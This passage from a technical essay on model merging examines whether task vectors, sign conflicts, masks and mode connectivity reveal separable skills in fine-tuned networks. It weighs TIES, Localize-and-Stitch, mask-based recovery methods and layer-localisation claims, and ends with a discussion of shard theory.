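Sign conflicts also occur between models fine-tuned for the same task, and whether a conflict exists can depend on the coordinates used to describe the network. A sign conflict alone therefore doesn't show that two tasks compete for a weight.

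Take the updates (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), which conflict in the second weight. Rotating both by 45 degrees removes the conflict:

| Coordinates | First update | Second update | Sign conflict | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | Second weight | 0.6 |
| Rotated | (0.35, 1.06) | (1.06, 0.35) | None | 0.6 |

The angle between the updates is the same, and so are their lengths. Only the axes have changed.

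The choice of axes also affects TIES. Suppose the second update is (1, −0.4) instead, and TIES trims nothing. In the original coordinates, TIES drops the −0.4 and gives (1, 0.5). In the rotated coordinates, the updates have no sign conflict, so TIES averages them, which gives (1, 0.05) after rotating back.

### Coordinate changes that preserve the function

Rotating all of a real network's weights together would usually stop it from working, but some coordinate changes are harmless because another part of the network can undo them. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains which changes are harmless for different network components. An activation function that acts on each neuron separately generally allows only reordering of the neurons. RMSNorm, a normalization step in many language models, also allows rotations.

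RMSNorm divides a list of numbers by their root-mean-square size, which rotation does not change. Rotating the activations passed between layers therefore leaves the model's outputs the same if the weights that produce and use them are adjusted to match. If RMSNorm also has a learned scale for each number, those scales must first be multiplied into the next weight matrix.

da Silva, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Fréchet Averages*, describe further cases. With an activation function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. In attention layers, one can mix the components of one matrix and undo the mixing in another.

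If the same change applies to the starting model and every fine-tuned copy, it has these effects:

| Coordinate change | Number of sign conflicts | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | Same | Same |
| Rescaling a ReLU neuron | Same | Can change |
| Rotation around RMSNorm | Can change | Same |
| Mixing in attention layers | Can change | Can change |

Rescaling can change the cosine similarity from 0 to almost 1. Suppose a neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, and two tasks change them by (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal updates. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 turns the updates into (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), whose cosine similarity is 0.9998. Every model, including the merged one, still computes the same function, so the interference between the tasks is unchanged.

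Averaging the two matrices of LoRA adapters separately causes a similar problem. If each matrix is a single number, B = 2 and A = 3 give a weight change of 6, and so do B = −2 and A = −3. Averaging the two B's and the two A's gives zero for both, so the merged weight change is zero. Averaging the products gives the correct result, 6. da Silva and colleagues conclude that adapters can look misaligned partly because of their coordinates.

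The coordinates are not completely arbitrary, though. Activation functions that act on each neuron separately make individual neurons meaningful units, and optimizers such as Adam adjust each weight separately. Sign conflicts may therefore contain some information about how training changed the weights, but they do not reliably measure whether two functions compete.

### Finding a small set of sufficient weights

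Researchers can look for a skill more directly by finding a small part of the task vector that can produce it. They do this with a mask, which marks each weight change as kept or dropped.

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, trained the masks. They gave each weight change a number m between 0 and 1 and minimized

loss(θ₀ + m ∘ τ) + c × (sum of all m)

The symbol ∘ means weight-by-weight multiplication. The first term rewards good performance on the task, the second penalizes large masks, and the constant c sets the balance between them. Rounding each m to 0 or 1 gives the final mask. Adding only the selected changes to the starting model recovered over 99% of the fine-tuned performance with about 1% of the weights.

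For twelve text tasks with RoBERTa, a BERT-style model, most pairs of masks had less than 5% overlap, measured as the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. Two random masks that each cover 1% of the weights would overlap by about 0.5%, so an overlap near 5% could still be ten times what chance predicts. Four sentiment tasks overlapped by more than 10%, and within the shared weights their task vectors had a cosine similarity of almost 1. This is some evidence that fine-tuning on related tasks makes the same changes to the same weights.

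He and colleagues also report that the masks concentrate in the LayerNorm weights, which rescale and shift activations. These weights make up only about 0.03% of RoBERTa, too little to fill most of a 1% mask, so the result probably means that the masks include an unusually large share of them.

To merge the tasks, He and colleagues added the selected changes to the starting model and averaged them wherever masks overlapped:

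| Method | Twelve text tasks | Eight image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task models | 81.1% | 90.5% |
| Task arithmetic, tuned | 67.5% | 70.1% |
| Merging only the selected weights | 75.9% | 79.9% |

Selecting fewer weights reduced interference but did not remove it. On the image tasks, the eight masks together covered about 7% of the weights, close to the 8% they would cover with no overlap. The merged model still scored more than ten points below the single-task models. If each mask works nearly perfectly alone, most of this loss must come from interactions between largely separate sets of weights.

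A small mask that can produce a skill may also not be the only place where the network stores it. The DARE results showed that many different subsets of the weight changes can be enough to produce a skill. To test whether the selected 1% is necessary, researchers could remove it and keep the other 99%. The size of a mask also depends on the coordinates. For example, a change to one weight, (1, 0), becomes (0.71, 0.71) after a 45-degree rotation, which has two nonzero entries instead of one.

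The choice of weights does matter for merging. *CASS* (2026) uses masks to select attention heads and neurons that are especially active on a task. Merging with these masks improved on task arithmetic. Random masks with the same structure and size did not consistently improve on it, and they made the merge worse on RoBERTa, so the benefit does not come simply from merging fewer weights.

### Recovering skills from ordinary merges

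In ordinary fine-tuning, every task can change every weight, so no list made before training can separate the tasks afterwards. Wang and colleagues constructed masks by comparing the summed task vectors with the original vector for each task. For task t, they kept a weight if

|τₜ| ≥ c × |τ_sum − τₜ|

This selects weights where the task's own change is large compared with the combined change from the other tasks. They used held-out data to choose c between 0.2 and 0.6 for each task, and applied the mask to the summed vector.

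They also tried a simpler mask that kept a fixed 10% of the weights for each task, chosen by size. The results were:

| Model | ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | ViT-B/32, 20 tasks | ViT-L/14, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.4% | 56.1% | 65.1% |
| Task arithmetic | 70.8% | 60.6% | 74.0% |
| Summed vector, mask chosen by size | 86.8% | 75.3% | 91.6% |
| Summed vector, mask chosen by comparison | 92.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% |
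| Single-task models | 92.8% | 91.3% | 94.7% |

The comparison masks recovered almost all the single-task accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that merging preserves the information about each task, but that interference prevents the merged model from using it.

However, some of the recovered information comes from the mask itself. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) uses learned masks to make networks with fixed random weights perform tasks. Those weights contain no skill without the mask, so recovering a skill with a mask does not always show that the weights already contained it.

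A simple calculation shows how much a comparison mask could contribute. Suppose eight task vectors have independent, normally distributed values with the same variance. Their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.35 to any one of them, and a comparison mask with c = 0.4 raises this to 0.57. If the merge left that task out, the similarity would be zero without the mask but 0.30 with it, because the mask selects weights that happen to have changed in the right direction. Real task vectors are not this regular, but a merge without the task would still be a useful control.

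Choosing weights by size provides better evidence. If such a mask uses only the positions of a task's largest changes, it contains no information about their direction. It would select changes with no particular relation to the task if applied to a merge that left the task out. The rise from 70.8% to 86.8% on eight tasks therefore probably comes from information in the merged weights.

Some weight changes were not selected by any mask, so no task seemed to need them. With ViT-B/32 and eight tasks, removing these changes raised the accuracy of the ordinary merge from 70.8% to 73.8%. Also removing the changes selected by only one mask raised it to 75.0%. Much of the improvement therefore came from removing changes that no task seemed to need, rather than from resolving conflicts over weights that several tasks needed.

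Later recovery methods add more information from outside the merged model. In *HR-Merge*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the merged update from each original task vector to get a residual. Adding back the largest 10% of a task's residual raised average normalized accuracy from 93.3% to 99.1% on the eight image tasks. They describe the lost accuracy as recoverable, and the experiment shows that a small correction recovers most of it. But the residual is exactly what the merged model lacks, and computing it requires the original task vector, so the result doesn't show that the merged weights already contained the missing information.

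The corrections also interfered with the other tasks. Huang and colleagues added each task's correction to the merged model and tested all eight tasks. Accuracy on the corrected task rose by an average of 5.1 points, but accuracy fell in all 56 pairings of a correction with another task, by an average of 11.7 points. The largest drop, 27.9 points, was on traffic signs after the correction for handwritten digits. These two tasks had relatively similar task vectors in the 2022 measurements, so similarity did not prevent the interference.

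In *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to produce a separate weight correction for each task. They report recovering over 95% of single-task performance without storing the single-task models. But they used the single-task model's weights as the training target for each correction, so the small network also stores information about the tasks.

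### Locating interference in layers

Interference could also be concentrated in certain layers. In *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, Zou (2026) trained two LoRA adapters for Qwen3-14B, one on medical text and one on instructions, and merged them in different proportions. When the medical adapter had a larger share, the merged model began to write out its reasoning even when instructed not to. Zou attributes this to a conflict in a low-dimensional subspace of the last 6 to 10 layers.

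The evidence for this location is weaker than the claim suggests. Zou compared a model's activations under an ordinary prompt and under one that forbade visible reasoning. The activations were nearly identical in early layers and diverged in the last 6 to 10, mostly along one direction. Classifiers trained on later-layer activations were also much better at predicting visible reasoning than those trained on earlier layers. But this comparison varies the prompt, not the adapters. Late layers help determine the next word, so two prompts that lead to different answers should produce different activations there even without a merge.

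The size of the effect is also uncertain. Zou reports that merging increased visible reasoning 3- to 15-fold compared with the instruction adapter alone. But the instruction adapter has a weight of zero in the "merged" model used for this figure, so the comparison is between two single adapters.

Zou then removed one direction from the scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens. In a model trained to reason step by step, this cut violations of the required format from over 80% to under 35%. The direction therefore affects visible reasoning, but because the edit acts after the last layer, it cannot show where a conflict between adapters arises.

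Zou compared the two adapters directly and found low cosine similarity overall, with somewhat higher values in later layers. This doesn't suggest a special conflict in the later layers, but cosine similarity is a poor measure of interference. In image models, Gargiulo and colleagues found the highest interference scores in early layers. A better test for adapters would be to apply the four-model comparison to each layer's activations and see where the interaction first appears and where it grows.

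### Connectivity and shared mechanisms

Researchers can also compare what two models have learned by checking for an error barrier on the line between their weights. A barrier might mean that the models solve the task by different mechanisms, but it can also come from mismatched coordinates, such as neurons in a different order. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that linear connectivity typically fails in the raw weights but often appears after researchers account for such symmetries.

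Models fine-tuned from the same starting weights mostly avoid this problem, so a barrier between them is more informative. For example, barriers separated the BERT classifiers in the first section that used different rules. But the evidence that their mechanisms differed came from specially built test sentences, not from the barriers alone.

The absence of a barrier is weaker evidence, because two models can have no barrier between them and still use different mechanisms. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the two inputs are always equal in the available data. A model with weights (1, 0) uses only the first input, and a model with weights (0, 1) uses only the second. Every model on the line between them gives the same correct output on this data, so there is no barrier. But on the new input (1, −1), the first model outputs 1, the second outputs −1, and the model with their average weights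 outputs 0.

The same limit applies to merging, because two models that merge well on ordinary test data may still rely on different features that usually occur together. Researchers can detect this by testing both models and the merge on examples where those features would lead to different answers.

### Shard theory

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory, the hypothesis that training builds several drives, each active in certain contexts, instead of a single overall goal. For example, a game-playing agent might develop one drive to collect coins when they are visible and another to reach an exit when it is near. Additive task vectors may seem to support this hypothesis because they suggest that a network can contain several separable tendencies.

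Clean merging would show only that such tendencies can coexist. The researchers created the separation by training on two datasets and storing two weight changes. A single training run gives one weight change with no marked parts, and it can be split in many ways. For instance, (2, 2) is the sum of (2, 0) and (0, 2), but also of (3, 1) and (−1, 1). Even if one split matches two separately trained task vectors, that doesn't show that the original run formed those parts.

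Interference would not refute shard theory either, because two dispositions could merge badly even if joint training would have formed them as separate, compatible drives. Drives that develop together in a single run can adjust to one another, but separately trained updates cannot. Joint training can also produce weight changes that no weighted sum of separately trained task vectors can reproduce, as happened with the activation oracles.

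A more relevant experiment would train one model, in a single run, to show two dispositions in different contexts. Researchers could look for a part of the weight change that produces each disposition, remove one part at a time, and check whether the other disposition survives, both in its own context and in situations where both are active. They would need random parts of the same size as a control, and fresh test data, because optimizing a mask to select weights can create a behavior as well as find an existing one.
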